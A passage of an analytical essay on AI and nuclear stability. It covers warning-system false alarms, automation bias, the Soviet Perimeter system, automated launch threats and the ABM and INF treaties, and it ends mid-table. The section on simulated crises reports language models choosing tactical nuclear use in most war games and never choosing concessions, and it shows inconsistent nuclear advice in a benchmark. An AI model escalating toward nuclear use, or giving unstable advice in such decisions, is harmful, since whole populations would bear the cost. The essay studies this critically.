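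Fast systems can also do damage before anyone understands what is happening. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, cites the 2010 stock market "flash crash", when automated trading wiped out around a trillion dollars of value in minutes. The market recovered, but a country could not undo a nuclear strike.

Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that faster conventional war would be so dangerous. Nuclear-armed states already plan for losing a conventional war under stress and with little time, and even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. These reasons are weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command networks, because an attack on one could also disable the other.

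Better tracking could shorten the time to decide more than any of this. A leader who trusts submarines at sea and dispersed mobile launchers to survive an attack can wait for days before ordering retaliation, instead of having to decide within 30 minutes. If the enemy could find the launchers, the leader would have to order them to fire before the enemy's warheads arrived, which would reduce the time to decide from days to minutes.

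### Launch on warning

If a government launches its missiles on warning, the incoming warheads hit empty silos, and the threat of such a launch can deter a disarming strike. In the earlier example of a strike on an alerted country, a 50 per cent chance that the country would launch on warning halved the attacker's chance of complete success.

The policy is dangerous because nobody can recall a ballistic missile. A government that launches on a false warning has started the war it was trying to deter. A leader who waits for the first explosions can be sure that the attack is real, but may lose the missiles in silos and perhaps the means to send a launch order.

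How much a country risks by waiting to launch depends on its arsenal. The United States could lose all its silos and still retaliate from submarines. China has fewer and noisier submarines, which gives it more reason to consider launching on warning, though it probably keeps too few warheads mounted on its missiles to launch many this way at present.

### The 1983 false alarm

Accounts differ on what Stanislav Petrov did after the Soviet warning system's false alarm on 26 September 1983. Horowitz writes that Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors, while Schwartz and Horowitz write that he decided not to pass the warning on. They agree that he was right to distrust the computer and that the outcome might have been very different if he had believed it.

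How far an officer should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. If q is the chance of an attack that day, h is the chance that the system detects a real one, and f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack, the chance that an alarm is real is:

P = hq / (hq + f(1 − q))

Suppose the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks.

| Chance of attack that day | Alarm is real, if false alarms come on 1 day in 10,000 | Alarm is real, if false alarms come on 1 day in 100,000 |
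|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99% |

*Calculated for an invented system. One false alarm in 10,000 days is about one every 27 years.*

In quiet times, an officer who dismissed every alarm from the older system would nearly always be right. But a government that already put the chance of attack that day at 1 in 1,000 would have good reason to believe the same alarm. An ambiguous signal can therefore look like proof to a government that already fears an attack.

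Software can add to that fear. The Soviet Union used a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. VRYAN was obedient in that it processed the data it received, but it produced misleading estimates. Such a biased estimate raises q, which makes a false alarm from a separate system look more convincing.

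The last column of the table also shows a drawback of better warning. Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten is a great improvement, but the remaining ones are harder to dismiss. An officer might have good reason to trust the newer system more than the older one, and so believe its alarm even when it is false.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much, even when a person is better placed to judge. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better. People with the aid missed events it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, American Patriot crews fired on friendly aircraft after wrongly trusting their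 system's identification of friend and foe.

A more accurate warning system could make a country less safe if officers trust it more and catch a smaller share of its false alarms. Suppose an old system raises a false alarm once every ten years, and the officers on duty catch nine out of ten. A false alarm would reach the country's leaders about once every 100 years. If a new system raises a false alarm only once every 30 years, but the officers trust it more and catch only half, one would reach the leaders about once every 60 years.

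Training can reduce overconfidence in AI. Horowitz reports that he and Lauren Kahn found such overconfidence among people with little knowledge or experience of the technology. Warning officers can practise on a system for years, but a head of government may never have used it before it warns of an attack.

### Testing without real attacks

Horowitz expects militaries to train warning software on simulated nuclear attacks, because nobody has a record of real ones comparable to the millions of photographs engineers can use to test software that recognises cats.

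Engineers can use the many space launches, missile tests and other harmless events of peacetime to measure how often the software mistakes such events for an attack, but rare errors take a very long time to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that a system raises fewer than one false alarm a century, its owners would need to run it for about 300 years without a false alarm. They could speed up the test by replaying old sensor data, but the recordings would not contain the jamming and unusual military activity of a future crisis.

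The chance of missing a real attack is even harder to establish, because it has to be estimated from simulations. Those simulations reflect what their programmers expect an enemy to do, much as VRYAN's data reflected what Soviet officials expected the United States to do.

Horowitz thinks these difficulties may make militaries cautious. They test their systems strictly and have strong reasons not to give up control over weapons of mass destruction. He also proposes a model of how trust changes as a technology develops. At first, enthusiasm leads people to expect more than the technology can do, so automation bias is most dangerous then. Disappointment or accidents may later lead them to trust it too little, which he calls a trust gap. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do.

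Too little trust can also be dangerous, because an officer might ignore a good system that has correctly identified a false alarm. But Horowitz suggests that a little distrust could be useful in attack detection, to guard against automation bias. He sees the greatest risk when a military is enthusiastic enough to deploy software that still has serious flaws. That risk is lower if progress is very fast, because developers may fix the flaws before deployment, or very slow, because nobody will want to deploy the system.

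When applied to nuclear warning, this model is weakest at its last stage. People learn how far to trust most technologies by seeing them succeed and fail. Officers may learn how a warning system behaves on ordinary days, but they cannot learn from experience how it handles a large nuclear attack until one happens.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was meant to allow retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working communications link to the leadership, it gave launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Horowitz notes that people disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

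Perimeter would act only after explosions, whereas launch on warning relies on reports of missiles in flight. A leader who trusted Perimeter could let a doubtful warning pass, knowing that somebody could still retaliate if the attack was real. This could have made a mistake like the one in 1983 less dangerous.

It also created a new danger, because one event could meet both of its conditions. An explosion from an accident or a limited strike might also have cut the link to Moscow. The official in the bunker would then have had to decide, with very little information, whether the government was dead or merely out of contact.

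In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, because new weapons would leave too little time to react. If such a system replaced the official in the bunker and obeyed perfectly, it would fire whenever its conditions were met, even if they had an innocent explanation.

### Whether secure states take fewer risks

Horowitz mainly argues that a state's choices about AI depend on its confidence in its second-strike capability. A state that expects its forces to survive gains little from faster warning or automatic launch, so it has less reason to accept software that might fail. If it fears losing them, it may think the speed is worth the risk.

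He suggests that this may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of the nuclear system. Russia considers itself weaker than the United States in conventional forces and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict, which could explain its interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers. Automation might tempt North Korea and perhaps Pakistan because they see their arsenals as vulnerable. Authoritarian leaders might also prefer machines that cannot refuse an order, since they often distrust their own soldiers.

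Horowitz acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to test the argument. Russia fits the argument only partly, because it keeps many of its warheads at sea, and its interest in uncrewed weapons seems to come as much from the weakness of its conventional forces as from doubts about its ability to retaliate. A state with such doubts also has alternatives to AI, such as the sealed letters Britain gives its submarine commanders.

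If Horowitz is right, a state that uses AI to hunt its rival's forces may also make the rival's warning system more dangerous, because the rival would have more reason to hurry its warning and launch procedures. The first state could then suffer the consequences of a false alarm. A state can also wrongly believe its forces are safe, as the Soviet navy did while American submarines were following Soviet ones. Such a state would take fewer risks with AI, but it might react badly if it suddenly discovered how exposed it was.

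### Threats backed by automatic launch

A government might also deliberately give up its time to decide. If a computer will fire whenever an enemy crosses a line, the enemy cannot hope that the leader will back down at the last moment. Such a system could be perfectly obedient, and its obedience would make the threat believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, he makes only a vague threat. In another, he says Russia will use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does so, and that he will make the decision himself. In the third, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect the missiles or aircraft.

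The researchers surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023. Everyone read the vague threat and then one of the two explicit ones. On average, people who read about the automatic system put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and the risk of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Of those who read about the automatic system, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read that Putin would decide.

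A second survey of about 1,060 people used milder wording and left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automatic threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 British members of parliament read all three versions.

| Average answer from members of parliament | Vague threat | Putin decides | Automatic launch |
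|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

*Results from Schwartz and Horowitz.*

The politicians did not find the automatic threat significantly more credible than Putin's own, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the politicians may have felt less certain about how a computer would behave, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

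Participants in the experiment were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this, and a rival might suspect a hidden override. The participants also had nothing at stake. The results are therefore better evidence that leaders might be tempted to automate a threat than that the threat would work. An automated threat would also leave no time to correct an error, so a sensor that mistook an airliner for a strike aircraft could start a nuclear war.

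### Language models in simulated crises

Governments may also use AI for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more extreme by accident, and the other side could not tell that it was an accident.

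In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of fighting. After one side took a nuclear action, including a threat, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident made GPT-5.2's action more severe.

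In open-ended war games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost all four games against other models. When the games had a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games against other models.

The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time to think about each one, so this result does not show that having less time to think is dangerous. The situation is closer to that of a government that expects to lose unless it acts soon. Payne also wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change. The rules encouraged escalation too, because the side that escalated further gained territory.

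*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the countries and adding sentences. They asked each of eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

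In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers. The combined rate of threats and use averaged 31 per cent when the model was advising North Korea and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was in danger and raised a nuclear strike as an option increased the combined rate by at most about 8 percentage points.

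The answers were also inconsistent. Models gave the same answer in all five attempts for only 43 per cent of crisis questions. For 24 per cent of all the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in at least one attempt and a non-nuclear option in another. Asking repeatedly would reveal the inconsistency, but an adviser in a hurry might ask only once.

The two studies seem to disagree about how readily models use nuclear weapons. Part of the difference comes from repetition. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use a nuclear weapon in 47 per cent of games. The rest of the gap, from 47 to 95 per cent, must come from other differences, such as the rules, the models and the way one side's escalation provoked the other's.

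### What model behaviour shows about human decisions

Neither study shows what human leaders would do with obedient AI. The models in Payne's games made the decisions themselves, whereas a president can reject a strike recommended by a system that only advises. The models also had no population to protect, and their only information about Hiroshima came from text.

Neither study compared the models with people facing the same choices, which matters because people also escalate in war games. Schwartz and Horowitz cite games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues with military officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command network chose to launch a nuclear attack.

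The studies are more useful as tests of advice, because they show that a model can change its recommendation when someone adds a deadline, names a different country or asks again. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model given instructions and documents for a particular job may behave differently and needs separate testing. Their multiple-choice format also left out options such as holding private talks or asking for more information, which would matter greatly in a real crisis.

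### What a person can prevent in two minutes

Most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If AI obeys its operators, it will not launch against their wishes, but human control still gives a person the chance to notice that the machine is mistaken or that the response is unwise.

A leader needs information that the AI did not produce in order to notice the AI's mistakes. Suppose a satellite system and a radar each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both would do so on the same day only once in a million days. Now suppose one AI program combines their data, and a flaw makes it report a nonexistent attack on one day in 10,000. The leader would see a convincing but false picture 100 times as often, and a second screen showing the same program's results would not help the leader notice the error.

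The leader may not know that AI produced the picture of events they are given. Shanahan points out that systems outside nuclear command, such as software that analyses drone footage or summarises intelligence, can influence what reaches the leader. In a crisis there may be no time to ask how these systems shaped the information. He wants American security officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

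General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making" but remain subordinate to human authority. Even if AI speeds up decisions and humans keep authority over it, a leader could still receive a false report sooner.

With only two minutes, a leader could hardly question the analysts or telephone the rival government. A rule requiring human approval would still prevent a launch if the leader hesitated, whereas an automatic system would fire the missiles unless someone intervened in time.

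That protection is much riskier for some countries than for others. An American president who let the two minutes pass might lose 400 land-based missiles but would still have the submarines at sea. A leader who believed the enemy could find every launcher and submarine might expect to lose the whole arsenal by waiting, and so would have the strongest reason to approve whatever the machine recommended.

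## What the ABM and INF treaties limited, and how they fared

Two of these dangers were already familiar in the Cold War, when people controlled every weapon. Missile defences might stop a retaliation weakened by a first strike, and missiles based close to an enemy's capital might leave its leaders only minutes to decide. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed the first danger with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, and the second with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles. The ABM Treaty ended in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019.

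### Why the superpowers limited their defences

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build a missile defence around Moscow. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* listed this among the events forcing the United States to decide whether to build its own, along with faster Soviet missile construction and China's nuclear progress.

US defence secretary Robert McNamara opposed a large missile defence system. He told a government meeting that Soviet planners assumed the United States would strike first, and wanted to be able to kill about 80 million Americans even after that strike. If American defences reduced that number, the Soviets would add missiles to restore it, and the United States would have to expand its defences again. He expected this to last two decades, cost each side $30–40 billion and leave neither better off.

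McNamara made the argument publicly in a September 1967 speech, summarised in the University of Toronto Libraries' *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*. He called the process the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon". He said that even "realistically potential actions" by one side would trigger a reaction from the other (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2014). He ended the speech by announcing a small American ABM system, officially to defend against China.

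The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, resisted when President Johnson and McNamara pressed him for strict limits on defences in June 1967. Soviet leaders changed their minds over the next few years, probably in part because American interceptors and multiple-warhead missiles were clearly better than their own. Talks began in November 1969, and the two governments signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. The US Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2.

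The ABM Treaty's preamble, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, gives two reasons for limiting defences. Limits would help curb the race in offensive weapons, as McNamara had argued, and would reduce the risk of nuclear war. The second reason rests on first-strike stability, because even a limited defence might stop the missiles a country had left after a disarming strike against it.

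### What the ABM Treaty allowed

The ABM Treaty banned any missile defence of a whole country, and also any "base" for one, meaning the parts from which a government could quickly assemble it. Each side could defend its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each site. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a regional defence. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow site, and the United States kept its site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which has been inactive since 1976, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ABM Protocol*.

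Counting interceptors was not enough, because a factory could make more in secret. The ABM Treaty's negotiators therefore paid particular attention to the large radars that would guide the interceptors. These radars took years to build and satellites could see the construction, so a government that started building them around the country would give its rival years of warning.

The limit on radars even had a formula. A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically and can follow many objects at once, which makes it useful for missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) gives the measure of a radar's potential, where P is its average power in watts and A is the area of its antenna in square metres:

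potential = P × A

Outside the permitted sites and test ranges, a radar's potential, its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, could not exceed 3 million unless the radar was for early warning, tracking objects in space or checking treaties. A radar with an average power of 10 kilowatts and an antenna of 300 square metres would be exactly at the limit. A satellite could measure the antenna fairly well, but analysts would have to estimate the power. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, so they would be of little use for tracking warheads falling on the interior.

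Other clauses of the ABM Treaty blocked ways to expand a missile defence quickly. Neither side could develop, test or deploy systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on land vehicles. Neither could build launchers that reloaded rapidly, or interceptors with several independently guided warheads. Each could have only 15 launchers at its test ranges.

Another clause barred both sides from giving other weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to intercept long-range missiles. Photographs cannot show whether a weapon has this ability, so the clause also banned testing these weapons "in an ABM mode". The American delegation explained that this would include firing a missile at a target that flew like a long-range missile. Such tests are visible from outside the country, so each side could check for them instead of the ability itself.

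The ABM Treaty did not provide for inspections. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other sensors, and promised not to interfere with the other side's sensors or deliberately hide anything from them. A joint commission discussed complaints. Either side could leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

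In 1983 American intelligence discovered a large phased-array radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 740 kilometres from the nearest border. The building was 30 storeys high, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). Soviet officials said the radar would track objects in space, which the ABM Treaty permitted.

They knew this was untrue. In an internal note of December 1986, published by the National Security Archive, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward over Soviet territory. According to the Archive, the CIA had worked out six months earlier that the radar would close a gap in the early-warning network, and concluded that the Soviet Union had built it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport.

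The radar violated the treaty but posed little of the danger that the treaty was meant to prevent. It was designed to operate at less than a tenth of the frequency that modern radars use to guide interceptors. A US congressional delegation that the Soviet Union admitted in 1987 found an unfinished building with ordinary windows and no protection against a nuclear explosion.

The dispute still damaged arms control for years. At a review of the treaty in 1988, the United States said new nuclear agreements were impossible until the Soviet Union demolished the radar. It also considered calling the radar a "material breach", which could have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to parliament that the radar was an "open violation". By May 1990 the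 Soviet Union had begun to take it down.

As the negotiators had hoped, satellites revealed the radar years before it could have worked, but they could not show what it was for. The visible features of a radar gave "only ambiguous conclusions" about whether it was for missile defence or early warning, according to American instructions for a treaty review reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*. The evidence did not change much between 1988 and 1989, but in that time Soviet leaders came to care more about good relations with Washington than about keeping the radar.

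### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, had cost about $20 billion by 1990. It included space-based weapons, which the ABM Treaty banned both sides from developing or testing.

In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have permitted such tests. The treaty defined a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, so supporters of the new reading argued that the ban on space-based systems covered only those three things. They said lasers and particle beams fell under a separate statement about systems based on "other physical principles", which left each side free to develop and test them.

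The word "currently" counts against the administration's new reading, since it suggests that the list would change with technology. The negotiating records also count against it. In September 1971 Sidney Graybeal, an American negotiator, asked his Soviet counterpart Viktor Karpov whether the ban on mobile and space-based systems covered "any type of present or future components", and Karpov agreed that it did. Every American negotiator except Paul Nitze rejected the new reading, and Congress restricted tests to those that the older reading allowed.

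The dispute had already spread to offensive weapons. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles, and perhaps all nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on space-based defences to laboratories and Reagan insisted on the freedom to test them, though no such defence existed then or has existed since.

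The ABM Treaty did not restrict defences against short-range missiles, but it drew no precise line between these and defences against long-range ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes how, in the 1990s, the United States sought an agreement that would leave its advanced defences against short-range missiles unrestricted. Russia wanted to limit them because it feared they might also work against its long-range missiles.

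### How the ABM Treaty ended

President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended for the United States six months later. Within days, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, builders broke ground in Alaska on a site the treaty had banned. The administration wanted a defence against "rogue states or terrorists", as Dawn's *The ABM Treaty* reported, and believed that the ban on mobile, sea-based and space-based systems hindered this.

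By then the two governments no longer saw the danger the same way. McNamara's argument applied to an enemy that could always afford more missiles, and North Korea could not build thousands. But interceptors aimed at North Korean missiles can also be used against Russian and Chinese ones, so neither Russia nor China could treat the withdrawal as a matter only between the United States and North Korea.

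The withdrawal did not lead to a rapid breakout. After 24 years, the United States has 44 interceptors to defend its mainland, fewer than half as many as the treaty allowed at a single site. They would still violate the treaty, because their purpose is to defend the whole country. Even a rich state with no legal limits has built such a system slowly, though Golden Dome could change the pace.

### Whether it restrained offensive forces

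The ABM Treaty did not stop the growth of multiple-warhead missiles, or MIRVs. The United States had developed them partly to overwhelm the defences around Moscow, and began testing them in August 1968. The Soviet Union followed within a few years. An interim agreement signed with the treaty froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit the warheads on each missile. By about 1990 each side had more than 11,000 strategic warheads.

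Without the ABM Treaty's limits, the arms race might have been much worse. Suppose, for illustration, that American planners wanted 400 warheads to get past Soviet interceptors, and that each interceptor had a 50 per cent chance of stopping one. They would need to fire 450 warheads against the 100 interceptors the treaty allowed. American intelligence reportedly predicted in 1972 that the Soviet Union might otherwise have 8,000 to 10,000 ABM launchers by 1980. The planners would need 4,400 warheads against 8,000 interceptors. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, recalled that the government had considered expanding its forces to 40,000 or 50,000 warheads to get through projected Soviet defences.

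The two sides might not have built such large defences even without the ABM Treaty. The US Senate approved the first part of an American system in 1969 by a single vote, and work on Moscow's system already seemed to be slowing. But the Soviet Union did build more than 9,000 launchers for anti-aircraft missiles, which no treaty limited, so it was willing to spend heavily on defences that might not work well.

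Anti-aircraft defences offer a rough comparison, because the United States and the Soviet Union competed over them without limits during the same years. The United States repeatedly had to find new ways past Soviet air defences, and paid for cruise missiles and stealth bombers to do so. It had less need to redesign its ballistic missiles to penetrate defences. The comparison is imperfect because ballistic missiles became much more accurate in this period, for reasons that had little to do with Soviet interceptors.

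Under the ABM Treaty, the Soviet Union kept about 100 interceptors instead of several thousand. Some critics still thought it had given up very little. Fisher (1989), in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, argued that it had barely slowed its work on strategic defence after 1972. But the treaty permitted much of that work, including research and the site at Moscow, so deployment is a better test of what the Soviet Union gave up.

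The treaty's effect on first-strike stability was also mixed. It kept defences too weak to make a disarming strike attractive, but MIRVs were making silos more vulnerable, and the treaty prevented either side from defending most of them. The United States had warned in 1972 that it might withdraw if the two sides did not reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years. They did not reach one, but at the 1977 review both governments agreed that the treaty had worked well and did not need to change.

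The ABM Treaty probably prevented a larger build-up but did not reverse the one already under way. Missile defence had helped to justify MIRVs, but they remained after the treaty limited it because, by 1972, the military services had paid for the missiles and found other uses for the warheads, such as attacking silos. Likewise, if states enlarge their arsenals because they fear AI-enabled tracking, a later agreement to limit that tracking may not shrink the arsenals.

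### Pershing II and the missiles in Europe

The INF Treaty dealt mainly with offensive missiles in Europe. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to replace its older missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate limits on both sides. According to the National Security Archive, NATO leaders saw this as a response to the SS-20, but Soviet leaders saw it as a threatening escalation. Burr (2009), in *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, quotes the historian Raymond Garthoff, who observed that the steps each side took to secure itself looked threatening to the other.

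The 572 missiles were 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, which would have taken hours to fly the same distance. The Pershing II worried Moscow most, and the CIA's *Answer on Pershing II* lists its range and short flight time among the reasons. The older Pershing I could not reach Soviet territory from West Germany. The Pershing II had an official range of 1,800 kilometres, enough to hit targets in the western Soviet Union but not Moscow.

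Soviet officials also knew that the manufacturer had originally claimed a range of 2,500 kilometres for the missile, enough to reach Moscow. At that range, it could threaten a decapitation strike with very little warning. American officials could repeat that the range was only 1,800 kilometres, but Soviet planners had no safe way to test this. A ban on the whole missile would make its exact range irrelevant.

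### What the INF Treaty destroyed, and how inspectors checked

The Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks when the first NATO missiles arrived in 1983, and returned in 1985. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987. It gave both countries three years to eliminate all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with the launchers and support equipment, and banned them from producing or flight-testing such missiles. It did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft.

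The INF Treaty covered conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, which made it much easier to check, because an inspector cannot easily tell which kind of warhead a missile will carry. A total ban is also easier to check than a ceiling of, say, 200 missiles, because a satellite photograph of a single missile is enough to show a violation.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, for a total of 2,692, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) shows the leaders of the American and Soviet teams signing the report on the last of these at Kapustin Yar in May 1991. The treaty did not require either country to destroy the nuclear warheads, which both could remove before destroying the missiles.

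Unlike the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty let each side send inspectors into the other's bases. They could check the declared numbers, watch the missiles being destroyed, confirm that bases had closed and return at short notice. They could also visit sites in allied countries that had hosted the missiles. According to National Security Archive (2019), the Soviet side, once the more secretive of the two, made most of the proposals for even more intrusive inspections.

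Inspectors were also stationed permanently outside one missile plant in each country. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, had assembled the SS-20 and still made a permitted long-range missile with a similar-looking first stage. Without inspectors checking what left the plant, the Soviet Union could have made SS-20s while claiming to make the permitted missile. A joint commission met 26 times in 13 years to negotiate the details and made 16 amendments to the procedures, according to the State Department.

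### The 9M729 and the end of the INF Treaty

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed, but the ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile could not fly 500 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by placing missile-defence launchers in Eastern Europe that, Russia said, could fire cruise missiles.

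According to American intelligence, Russia had tested the missile over a long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile over a shorter range from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test might look legal on its own, but together they would help Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

A photograph of the 9M729 cannot show its range. Continuing inspections for longer might not have settled the question either, because the permanent inspectors had monitored a plant that made ballistic missiles, and the 9M729 is a cruise missile. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

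Air & Space Forces Magazine blames "blatant violations by the Russians" for the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty. Washington also had reason to leave because China had never joined and was free to build large numbers of missiles in the banned range. Chekov (2024), a Russian scholar, also lists the treaty's restriction to two countries as one of its controversial features, along with its narrow scope and unequal reductions. In August 2025 Russia said it would no longer observe its self-declared moratorium on deploying missiles the treaty had banned.

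The Soviet Union admitted that its Krasnoyarsk radar violated the ABM Treaty and demolished it, whereas Russia never conceded that the 9M729 missile broke the INF Treaty. The radar was much harder to explain away, since anybody could check where it stood and which way it faced. Even so, the Soviet government denied the violation for six years and gave in when it wanted a new agreement. By 2019 neither Russia nor the United States valued the relationship, or the treaty, enough to make a similar concession.

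### Stability or alliance politics

In the preamble to the *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles* (1987), the United States and the Soviet Union named strategic stability as their objective. The Soviet Union was willing to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States did, which is evidence that stability was its aim. It gave up 654 SS-20s, which could not reach most of the United States, in exchange for the elimination of an American missile that might have killed Soviet leaders before they could respond.

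Much of the INF treaty's history is easier to understand as alliance politics. NATO's 1979 decision was meant to unify the alliance and reassure Europeans that the United States would defend them. The new missiles weren't needed just to hit Soviet targets, because American submarines could already do that. More than four-fifths of them were slow cruise missiles, which gave NATO a visible commitment in several countries but were poorly suited to a surprise attack. The final agreement also depended on the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, giving up his country's older Pershing missiles.

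The INF Treaty did not limit submarine-launched missiles, though one fired from near the coast can arrive as quickly as a Pershing II could. A treaty designed only for stability would have covered them too. The United States and the Soviet Union still had well over 20,000 nuclear warheads each. Gorbachev also agreed to the treaty because he wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending.

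Alliance politics therefore explains why the American missiles were in Europe and why the INF Treaty left out sea-based missiles. Fear of a short-warning attack helps explain why Moscow gave up so much to have the American missiles removed. The ABM Treaty is better evidence that concern for stability can motivate an agreement, because no ally's politics obliged either side to limit its own missile defenses, though both governments also wanted to save money.

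### Four conditions, and how AI changes them

The two treaties limited countable objects that both governments thought were dangerous. The rivals were roughly equal, so neither expected to win by refusing limits. Cheating on a useful scale would have taken years.

| Condition | ABM Treaty | INF Treaty | AI software | Sensors, interceptors and launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable objects | Interceptors, launchers and large radars | Missiles, launchers and bases | No | Mostly yes, but their quality is hard to see |
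| Shared view of the danger | From about 1969 until the 1980s | From about 1985 until the 2010s | Little sign of it | Partial |
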